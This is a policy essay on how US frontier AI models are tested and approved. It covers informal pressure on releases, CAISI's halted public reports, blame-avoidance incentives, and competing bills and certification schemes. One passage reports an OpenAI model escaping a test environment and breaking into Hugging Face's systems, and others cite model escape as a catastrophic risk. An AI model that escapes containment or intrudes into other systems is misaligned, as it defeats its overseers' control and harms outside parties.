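Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Sam Altman in June and warned him not to release the model publicly without approval from government agencies. If the call happened as described, the administration treated its permission as necessary and then denied having given any. The denial could still be legally correct, because no statute required permission. But Lutnick's department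 had just forced Anthropic's models off the market, so Altman had good reason to take the warning seriously.

Suppose criminals had used GPT-5.6 to attack a hospital that August. Officials could have said that OpenAI chose when to release the model, and OpenAI could have said that CAISI had tested it. Informal influence lets officials delay a release without signing anything that a congressional committee could later cite at a hearing. That gives them a reason to prefer informal influence to formal approval, but it doesn't show why this official issued this denial.

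There are at least two other explanations, legal caution and politics. Section 3(c) of the June executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, gives officials no authority to create a licensing requirement, so confirming an approval would have raised the question of what power they had used. The administration had also come into office dismissing AI safety rules. A former federal official told CyberScoop, in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, that because of this early rhetoric the administration had no better way to describe what it now wanted than "let's test it and institute guardrails". President Trump had put off signing an earlier draft, which included a 90-day testing period, hours before the planned announcement, partly because he feared it would hurt US companies competing with China. An official who worked for him might have avoided the word "approval"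 without thinking about blame.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In the same month as the reported phone call, the administration restricted what the public could learn from government tests. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order. The article's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, also said that White House officials had made CAISI take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) had reported at the time that the page was missing but could not establish why.

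CAISI kept testing models and sharing its results inside the government, so the instruction kept those results from the public but not from officials. Hiding results is a different problem from not testing, because officials who have tested a model can still act on what they found.

The halt outlasted the work on the executive order. The White House finished its framework in early August, and that month Congress began asking why CAISI was not publishing its research. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was still not publishing it.

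CAISI still did some public work. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, along with Scale's own results for about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much a model adds to what a user could do without it. CAISI could apparently still help publish methods, while its verdicts on particular models stayed private.

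CBS News reports that the unpublished August framework does not require the government or a developer to disclose even that a review took place. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra because Altman mentioned it. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for records about the framework, and the government then handed over 132 pages. However, Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

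People who spoke to the Journal gave two explanations for the halt. Security officials worried about what powerful models could do, and some of their colleagues thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing. A White House spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together. Nobody in the article suggests that officials feared being blamed for what CAISI's reports contained. That fear may have played a part, but there is no public evidence of it so far.

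### When knowing costs more than not knowing

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn something because the knowledge would create a duty or remove an excuse. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, players chose to take either $6 or $5. When they could see that taking $6 left another person with $1, while taking $5 gave both people $5, about three-quarters took $5. In another version, the other person's payment was hidden until the player clicked a button, which was free. About 44% never clicked, and when the payments were the same as in the first version, only 38% of players took $5.

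People also seem to forgive ignorance more easily than knowledge. In a 2014 experiment by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber, observers gave lighter punishments to players who had chosen to stay ignorant than to players who had knowingly caused the same unfair result. These were small games for small sums, so they show that the motive exists, but not how often it affects public officials.

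The following invented example shows how it could. A model has a 5% chance of causing harm if released. A test would catch 80% of dangerous models and would never flag a safe one. If harm occurs, the official receives 20 units of blame when nobody tested the model and 80 when the official knew about the danger. If the model was tested and passed, the blame might be 20, because people accept that the official made an honest mistake, or 100, because the official vouched for a dangerous model. Blocking a model brings the official 1 unit of complaints from the developer.

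| What the official does | Blame if the test finds the danger, or would have (4% of cases) | Blame if the test misses it, or would have (1% of cases) | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Tests without power to block | 80 | 20 | 3.4 |
| Tests with power to block, and people forgive a miss | 1 | 20 | 0.24 |
| Tests with power to block, and people punish a miss | 1 | 100 | 1.04 |

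An official who cannot block a model can expect much less blame by not testing it, because the test would mostly produce proof that the official knew of the danger. If the official can block the dangerous models that the test finds, testing lowers expected blame from 1.0 to 0.24. But if a dangerous model that the test misses brings 100 units of blame, expected blame with testing rises to 1.04. The official is then again slightly better off not testing, even though testing would cut the chance of harm from 5% to 1%.

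The limit is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of dangerous models that the test catches, B the cost of blocking, M the blame for a miss and U the blame when nobody tested. An official with power to block prefers to test when

sB + (1 − s)M < U.

With the numbers above, M must be below 96. The chance of harm cancels because it multiplies both sides. Officials are more willing to use better tests. M could be as high as 191 if the test caught 90% of dangerous models, but would have to stay below 39 if it caught only half.

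Even if a regulator can't block a model, testing it can still protect the public if developers act on the warnings. Suppose developers fix or withhold the model after half of all warnings. The chance of harm then falls from 5% to 3%, but the official's expected blame is 1.8, compared with 1.0 for not testing. Testing would lower the official's expected blame only if developers acted on more than three-quarters of warnings.

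A legislature could instead make testing compulsory, so that skipping it drew 100 units of blame. The expected blame for not testing would then be 5.0, and even a powerless official would prefer to test. But that official would still have a reason to choose a poor test, because if people forgave misses, a test that caught nothing would bring expected blame of 1.0, compared with 3.4 for the test that works.

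CAISI's situation resembles the second row of the table. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government forced them offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence on that decision. Nobody in government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on its results. Yet CAISI continued to test, which we would not expect from the example. Its scientists may care more about finding dangers than about avoiding blame, and testing is the centre's main purpose. A general-purpose agency with many other jobs could more easily neglect testing.

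### Official acts that stop short of approval

Governments often examine a product and then state that they have not approved it. In the United States, a company must usually register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling them to the public. SEC staff may read the registration documents and ask for changes before the commission declares the registration effective. But the prospectus, which describes the offer to investors, must state that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, and claiming otherwise is a crime.

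By law, a registration takes effect 20 days after filing, but companies usually file a notice that postpones this date until SEC staff have finished their questions. They wait for the government, much as OpenAI did, even though it says it approves nothing. The disclaimer is accurate because the staff check whether the company has disclosed what investors need to know and leave investors to decide whether the shares are worth buying.

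A company may conclude that experts generally recognise a food ingredient as safe and, under a 2016 rule, can choose whether to notify the FDA. If the FDA finds no problem with the company's reasoning, it sends a letter saying it has no questions "at this time", and the conclusion remains the company's own. A company that expects a bad answer can ask the FDA to stop evaluating its notice, and the agency then closes the file without deciding whether the ingredient is safe. In March 2025 the US health secretary told the FDA to explore requiring companies to notify it.

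Responsibility is divided differently in space tourism, where the FAA licenses commercial launches to protect property and people on the ground, but not passengers. The operator must tell passengers in writing that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying them. Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating passenger safety until 2028, to give a young industry time to develop.

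These disclaimers give the public useful information about what the government did, unlike the GPT-5.6 denial, which came from an unnamed official and left out what CAISI had tested and found. A better statement might be that CAISI had tested whether a named version of the model could help with cyberattacks, had not tested whether it could help with biological weapons, and had not judged whether it was safe to release.

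Such a statement would also help stop developers from exaggerating. De Mooy suggests that the voluntary framework could attract developers by letting them say that their models had successfully completed a government security review. Customers could easily mistake that for approval. Congress could make it illegal to claim approval, as it did for shares, but a disclaimer would be hard to justify if officials had decided when the model could be released.

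### Reviews that depend on a referral

An agency can also avoid a difficult decision if nobody sends it the case. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created a special review for research that might make a dangerous pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. The agency funding the research, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), decided which projects to refer to a committee at HHS. Over the next five years the committee reviewed only about three projects, by most counts, and it did not publish its members' names or its discussions.

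The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the policy in January 2023. The policy required NIH to refer a project if it could be "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen of this kind, but set no standard for deciding what was reasonable to anticipate. Two careful officials could therefore disagree about whether NIH had to refer the same proposal.

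In one project that NIH did not refer, the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology experimented on bat coronaviruses. NIH judged that the work was not reasonably anticipated to produce such a pathogen, but told EcoHealth to report immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The HHS inspector general found in 2023 that NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on following this condition, and that EcoHealth had submitted a progress report nearly two years late. NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too different from the covid virus to have become it.

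The condition shows that NIH staff had thought about the danger but kept the decision to themselves. A referral would have brought delay and outside criticism to a project their own agency had chosen to fund. This fits the theory of avoidance, but there could also be innocent reasons for so few referrals. The definition was narrow and excluded some work on vaccines and disease surveillance, and scientists may have avoided proposing experiments that would trigger the review. No public evidence establishes that NIH staff withheld projects to escape scrutiny.

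In May 2025 President Trump paused federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and ordered a new policy. The lesson for AI is that it matters who starts a review. The August framework is voluntary, so officials may never consider whether it covers a model unless the developer asks. A law could reduce this risk by having a separate office check a random sample of the models that nobody referred for review.

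### Why developers might avoid tests too

A developer has a similar reason to avoid a test if victims could later use the result in court. An internal report describing a weakness would help victims show that the developer knew about the danger, and in many US states a company that knowingly ignores a danger may also have to pay punitive damages. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argued in 1997 that injury law can reward makers of toxic products for not studying them, because victims must prove that the product made them ill and may have little evidence if the manufacturer has done no research.

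Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a $500 million loss, and a test would catch the danger in 80% of those cases. Victims who sue have a 30% chance of winning if no report shows that the developer knew of the danger, and an 80% chance if one does. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of the test.

| What the developer does | Average cost if a repair costs $20 million | Average cost if a repair costs $300 million |
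|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Tests and repairs any danger it finds | $2.3 million | $13.5 million |
| Tests and releases the model anyway | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |

A developer has the strongest incentive to avoid learning about the dangers that are hardest to fix. It should test if repairs are cheap, but if a repair would cause months of delay and cost $300 million, it saves money by not testing, even though the repair would prevent a $500 million loss.

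Courts do not always accept ignorance as an excuse. In product cases, they commonly hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, which can include a duty to test. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. But a developer that never thought of a test would not meet that standard, and victims would find it hard to prove that a developer's managers had thought of one and decided against it.

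The developer may also want to avoid a particular test. If the official does too, they can leave it out of the plan without discussing why. An outsider who later reads the file will find results for every test on the list and may not notice the omission.

### Innocent reasons not to approve or publish

An agency may decline to approve a model because it lacks the expertise to judge it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit testing experts because private companies pay them much more, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI received $10 million from Congress that year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer reports that a loan spread over two years brought the total to about $15 million.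 Staff with so little money would be right to refuse to certify that a model is safe.

A regulator might also avoid approving models to protect its independence. A tester that approves nothing has no past approvals to defend, and the same is true of air crash investigators. When the British government launched what is now UK AISI in 2023, it said the institute did not aim to designate any system as "safe". That leaves the institute free to publish problems with a model it has already tested.

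But separating testing from approval does not guarantee independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that officials there could alter or tone down CAISI's findings, while others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

Some results also need to stay secret for a while. A report that explains how a model broke into a hospital's network could help criminals do the same before the hospital repairs its systems. Secrecy is harder to justify for the dates of a review or the type of danger examined. De Mooy points out that the US government has long published the technical limits in its export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could therefore tell whether the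 rules applied to them.

Finally, officials may lack the legal power to approve frontier models. Mark and Scher found no existing agency that could license these models in general, so an official who refuses to call a review an approval may simply be following the law.

An agency's behavior can help distinguish these explanations from deliberate avoidance. An agency short of expertise would ask for more staff and welcome access to new models, while one that wanted to stay ignorant would turn both down. Kratsios said that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", and CAISI has continued to test, which counts against the idea that the US government as a whole is trying not to know. The refusal to publish even the non-technical parts of the framework is more suspicious, because it makes officials harder to hold responsible, whether or not anyone intended that.

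### Making somebody answer for the decision

A deadline can stop officials from influencing a release indefinitely without making a decision. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government uses a specific legal power to stop it. Before then, officials would have to choose from a fixed list: let the model proceed, attach conditions, limit its deployment, delay it for a set time to gather evidence, or restrict it under a named law.

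Officials could still avoid a decision by letting the deadline pass, so the list would work better if those who missed it also had to sign a statement recording which tests they had finished. The regulator would also need enough staff to meet any deadline, given the evidence that the FDA's deadlines affected the timing of its drug approvals.

Published reasons would make informal pressure harder to deny. On 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified letter explaining its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they also warned that an unpredictable process could push customers towards Chinese models. De Mooy would require a written explanation for each decision and a way to appeal. The agency would also have to publish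 annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If it failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

The Cato Institute says the government justified its action against Fable 5 with verbal evidence and no expert report. A developer cannot easily dispute unwritten reasons. Officials could still write vague reasons to protect themselves, so a statute would have to specify what an explanation must contain, including the evidence they relied on and any important test they left out.

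Another remedy is to name the person who accepts the risk. Before a US federal agency runs a computer system, a senior "authorizing official" must review the system's security plan, the results of an independent assessment and a list of weaknesses that still need repair. The official then signs an authorisation or refuses it. Staff can do the preparatory work, but the official cannot delegate the decision. The signature records that a named person knew about the remaining risks and judged them acceptable, which is much easier to defend than a claim that the system is secure.

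This procedure fails if an agency can ignore it. The Office of Personnel Management handles records on federal employees. In November 2014 its inspector general reported that 11 of the agency's computer systems were running without a valid authorisation, and recommended that the director consider shutting them down. The agency kept them running. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, and the director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned that July. The missing authorisations did not necessarily cause the theft, but they made it hard for her to answer when Congress asked who had accepted the risk.

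An agency's computer system mainly puts the agency's own work and records at risk, whereas a frontier model can harm people worldwide. A named AI official would therefore have much more responsibility and, as the analysis of blame suggests, might refuse too many models. Requiring the same signature to refuse or delay a model would help, because the official would then have to defend those decisions too.

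Officials and developers also need some protection when they test in good faith. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally does not penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could reduce penalties for a developer that runs a demanding test, reports the result promptly and fixes the weakness. The developer would lose that benefit if it hid the result or did nothing.

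Keeping the test results out of court altogether would be riskier. That would remove most of the developer's reason to avoid testing, but it could leave injured people without the evidence they need. A compromise would let them see the results but forbid them to argue that the developer was careless merely because it had looked for dangers.

The protection for officials should cover problems they honestly missed, unless they were careless. Investigators could judge this only if the official had recorded, before the model's release, what the testers tried and how long they spent.

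## Which approval designs have been proposed?

Most federal proposals of 2026 would let officials stop a frontier model but would not require their approval first. A few would make developers wait for the government, and others would leave much of the judgement to private certifiers.

The designs differ in who decides, what happens if nobody decides, what evidence the decision requires, how approval affects liability and who is responsible for a mistake. A bill can be strict on one point and weak on another. For example, it might require every developer to submit its model for testing but give officials no way to act on a bad result.

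Congress had passed none of the federal bills by early December, and any that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump could veto them. Divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

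### Making developers wait

Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act comes closest to the way drugs are approved. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. Companies would also need a charter, renewed every ten years, and Congress would decide on charters for those worth $1 billion or more. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, so they could be prosecuted for lying about a model.

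Jayapal released the plan as a framework on 1 October and had not introduced a bill by late November. A vote in Congress on each large company's charter would make Castro's worry about political decisions much more serious, because a developer that had angered the majority party might never get one.

Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises S. 2938, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems at the Department of Energy. A developer that deployed such a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day, but one that took part could release its model even if it did badly in testing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee in September 2025.

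Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused could be fined $100,000 or more for each day the model was on sale. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the developer would not need approval or have to fix anything the NSA found. The bill also has no rule for what happens if the NSA hasn't finished testing after 21 days. Since release doesn't depend on the tests, the developer could presumably release the model anyway.

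This would put NSA officials in the same position as the hypothetical official who can test models but not block them. They could learn that a model was dangerous, send the developer guidance, and later have to explain to Congress why they had done no more.

PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that Warner later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and give testers 45 days of access before release, more than twice as long as under the Secure AI Act. The extra time could matter for attacks that take specialists weeks to develop, but a longer access period does not by itself require anyone to decide whether the model is safe enough.

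### Blocking a model after finding a danger

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for AI developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the tests, and had published no text. They were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

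The duty of care could help the victims of the hypothetical hospital attack only if they could rely on it in court. If only the commerce secretary could enforce it, the hospitals would still have to rely on ordinary state injury law. Warner had a different complaint, telling Reuters that much of the bill concerned reports after an incident and that Congress could not wait for one to happen, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

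Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with two more members from each party, and the House referred it to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's text is published, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains how it would work.

Developers would publish their safety procedures and a report on each new model. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed private certifier. The certifier would continuously assess the developer's safeguards and could see its unredacted records at any time, but it would not approve releases. If it found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

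The secretary could then suspend the model, including the developer's internal use of it. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. By comparison, the Commerce Department kept its controls on Fable 5 for 18 days without publishing its reasons.

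Because these orders expire, a model would return to the market if the department did not renew its order. This protects developers from an official who keeps asking for one more test, but an overworked department could miss a renewal and let a dangerous model back onto the market.

The Act would require developers to report much smaller events than those that would justify a suspension order. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident don't require any harm. But a suspension would require a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

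That wording matters for the hospital attack, which caused $2 billion in losses, only $300 million of it from ruined equipment and erased records. If lost income did not count as property damage, the attack would reach the threshold only by killing or seriously injuring at least 50 patients.

The Act defines acceptable safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The certifier, a private company, would therefore be deciding how much risk the public should bear in return for a better model, a judgement that legislatures or public agencies normally make.

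### Asking a judge first

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill, which was still private in November. Under the bill, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

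The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act before the developer goes to court, so a safe model that officials wrongly judge dangerous stays off the market until someone reverses the order. Anthropic's draft requires the department to persuade a judge before it can act. Even if officials are right that a model is dangerous, it stays available until the judge rules. Judges can issue temporary orders quickly, but they would need to understand the evidence first.

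A hearing before a judge strongly protects against retaliation, and Anthropic has good reason to want one. The public evidence about Fable 5 seems unlikely to have met the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

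The AI Kill Switch Act addresses how to stop AI systems, not which ones to release. The Framework (2026) reports that Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, days after an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A reliable way to shut down a model would be useful under any of these approval designs. However, it would work only on computers that the developer or the government can reach, and someone would still have to decide when to use it.

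### The fight over state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Its main targets are the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary under which the bill would preempt only state laws weaker than its own requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later she had still not released the full text. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

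Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, wants one national standard. He argued at a debate that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a reasonable concern about state AI laws in general, but a weak argument here, because the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they can afford to file a second report.

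Opponents fear that Congress will replace good state laws with a weaker federal law. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to let states go further than federal law. The coalition also called for binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits. Some conservatives also oppose overriding the states. Rep. Chip Roy called it a "non-starter" when Obernolte's earlier draft appeared, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

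Trahan's change creates a new difficulty because a state law could be stronger than federal law on one point and weaker on another. For example, a state could require incident reports within 24 hours but audits only every two years, while federal law could allow 72 hours for reports but require annual audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. The simplest answer would be to compare each duty separately.

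Whether the Act would block injury claims matters more to victims. The Act preserves generally applicable laws, so the hospitals could probably still sue for negligence. But in *Riegel*, a clause about state "requirements" also blocked lawsuits, so a developer might argue that a verdict faulting its audits imposed a new auditing obligation. Congress could prevent that argument by stating in the Act that injury claims survive.

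### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes that the government authorise several private bodies, and that a developer could choose to submit to one of them. If the body confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from injury claims over customers' misuse of its models.

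Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough to changes in AI. He proposes competing bodies, which could try different methods. Participation would be voluntary, so developers would join only if the scheme was better for them than existing law. He would certify companies rather than individual models because developers update their models almost weekly.

If no certifier acted, a developer could still release its model but would remain liable as usual. Protection from liability is worth more when the risk is higher. Suppose there is a 4% chance of the $2 billion hospital attack and the victims would have a 50% chance of winning. Protection from their claims would be worth 4% × 50% × $2 billion, or $40 million, so the developer would gain from any certification that cost less than that. If the chance of an attack were 0.4%, the protection would be worth only $4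 million. The offer would therefore appeal most to developers with the most dangerous products, which is good if certification makes those products safer and bad if the developers mainly want the protection.

In the hospital case, the victims would recover nothing from a certified developer because criminals misused the model. They could still sue if the model had caused the damage by malfunctioning without being misused. As with other forms of immunity, the developer would have little financial reason to exceed the required standard, which in this design a private body would set.

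### What the states have done

California considered a similar exchange in SB 813. An earlier version would have shielded developers from injury claims if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an August 2026 essay from the Institute for Law & AI. The essay describes the bill as having failed that session, but Governor Gavin Newsom reportedly signed it in September, along with another bill, AB 1405. These accounts conflict, and even if he did sign SB 813, the final version may not have included the shield, so developers cannot safely assume that certification protects them in California.

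The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and would have let people report auditors' misconduct. A public record of complaints could help a developer or a victim identify a careless auditor, but it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient one.

LawAI reports that a Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five private certifiers in a pilot scheme. Certification would help a company in court, but victims could still win if they showed that the certifier had missed something important.

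### Who chooses the referee?

LawAI objects that under these schemes a developer would usually select and pay its own certifier. Suppose a certifier earns $10 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. If it refuses to certify a model, it may lose that $50 million. If it certifies the model, there is a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost it $500 million in damages and lost business. The expected loss from certifying is only $10 million, so the certifier has a financial reason to do it.

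Supporters reply that the government could withdraw a careless certifier's licence, and the certifier would then lose all its clients rather than one. The FRONTIER Act would also punish certifiers' false statements and have Congress's auditors report every year on whether certifiers remain independent of the industry. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the result. That rule would prevent an open bribe, but the certifier would still know that it could lose next year's contract if it gave an unfavourable report.

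Changing who chooses the certifier addresses the problem more directly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to select and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists gave some factories a randomly chosen auditor. A central fund paid these auditors, and other testers repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

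An AI regulator could assign and pay certifiers in the same way. Checking their work would be harder than checking a measurement of chimney smoke, which a second tester can repeat. A second tester may not be able to tell whether the first was right to call a model safe enough, but the regulator could at least have another team try to defeat the same safeguards.

LawAI would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to look for problems. But insurance has this effect only if victims can win their claims. If a developer had Ball's protection, its insurer would not have to pay for misuse and would have no reason to investigate that risk. Insurance also gives weak incentives to prevent disasters whose damages would far exceed the policy's limit.

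According to King & Spalding, AI companies have proposed a single self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers. With only one body, developers could not shop around for a lenient certifier, but they might still influence it through funding and appointments. Victims might also have no claim against it, because US courts generally give bodies like FINRA immunity from damages when they act as regulators.

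### When victims can sue a certifier

European courts have spent years on this question because of breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For most medical devices, the EU relies on private "notified bodies", which manufacturers choose and pay, rather than approving the devices itself. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland in 1997, then filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

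PIP collapsed, so patients sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that surprise visits or a check of PIP's purchase records would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take every step needed to investigate. National law would determine whether patients could claim damages.

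Schmitt lost her case in Germany that year. But in 2020 Germany's highest civil court accepted that these rules exist partly to protect patients, so a notified body that breaks them can owe damages. French judges were more willing to find fault. They noted that in 2004 PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV Rheinland liable to women who received implants from September 2006 onward.

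Under US law, a company that takes on safety work for someone else may also be liable to the people that work was meant to protect, even if they have no contract with it. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware let a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher pursue his claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design.

These cases suggest that victims of an AI disaster would have their best claim if the certifier had ignored a warning, such as an outside researcher's report of a way around the safeguards. They would have a weaker claim if the developer had secretly swapped the model after an honest review. The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. An AI law could likewise require certifiers to test the version that customers use, without telling the developer when.

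A law that protected certified developers from lawsuits would lead victims to sue the certifier instead, which might be a small company with little money. If the certifier were also protected, the hospitals might have nobody left to sue except criminals they cannot find. A legislature that adopts Ball's exchange should therefore require certifiers to carry insurance.

### Approvals that expire, cover less or leave liability alone

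Some designs fall between full approval and a power to block. One is an approval that expires on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it. This deals with officials' reluctance to withdraw an approval, because the developer has to show that its model is still safe enough. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC's staff seemed to want proof of danger before they would shut the plant. The EU already gives some drugs a conditional authorisation that must be renewed every year.

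Conditions are weaker when the approval has no expiry date. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker run another trial. The trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while the company contested its withdrawal.

Expiry dates also create a lot of work. Suppose developers release 15 new models a year, each stays in use for two years, and approvals last six months. Each model would need one first review and three renewals, so the regulator would have to complete 60 reviews a year instead of 15. Officials might start renewing approvals without a real review, especially once hospitals depended on a model. If they fell behind, useful models would go offline for no safety reason. A short automatic extension could prevent that, provided the regulator had to publish each one.

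Regulators could also limit the approval to named risks, so that officials don't have to sign a general claim of safety that the tests can't support. But if a developer and an official both feared what the tests for a risk would show, they could still leave that risk off the list.

A legislature could discourage that omission by letting approval help the developer in court only on the risks that officials had examined. The developer would then have a reason to ask for more tests. It might still avoid a test it expected to fail, so the law would need a minimum list that neither the developer nor officials could shorten.

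A legislature can also require approval without changing liability law. The developer would then have a reason to keep monitoring its model and fixing problems after release, and victims could still sue. But the developer would pay for the regulator's tests and could still lose in court, which could lead it to withhold some useful products. This design would not reduce officials' fear of blame, so it works better if a named official explicitly accepts the remaining risk. Victims would also not be fully compensated if a disaster caused more damage than the developer could pay for.

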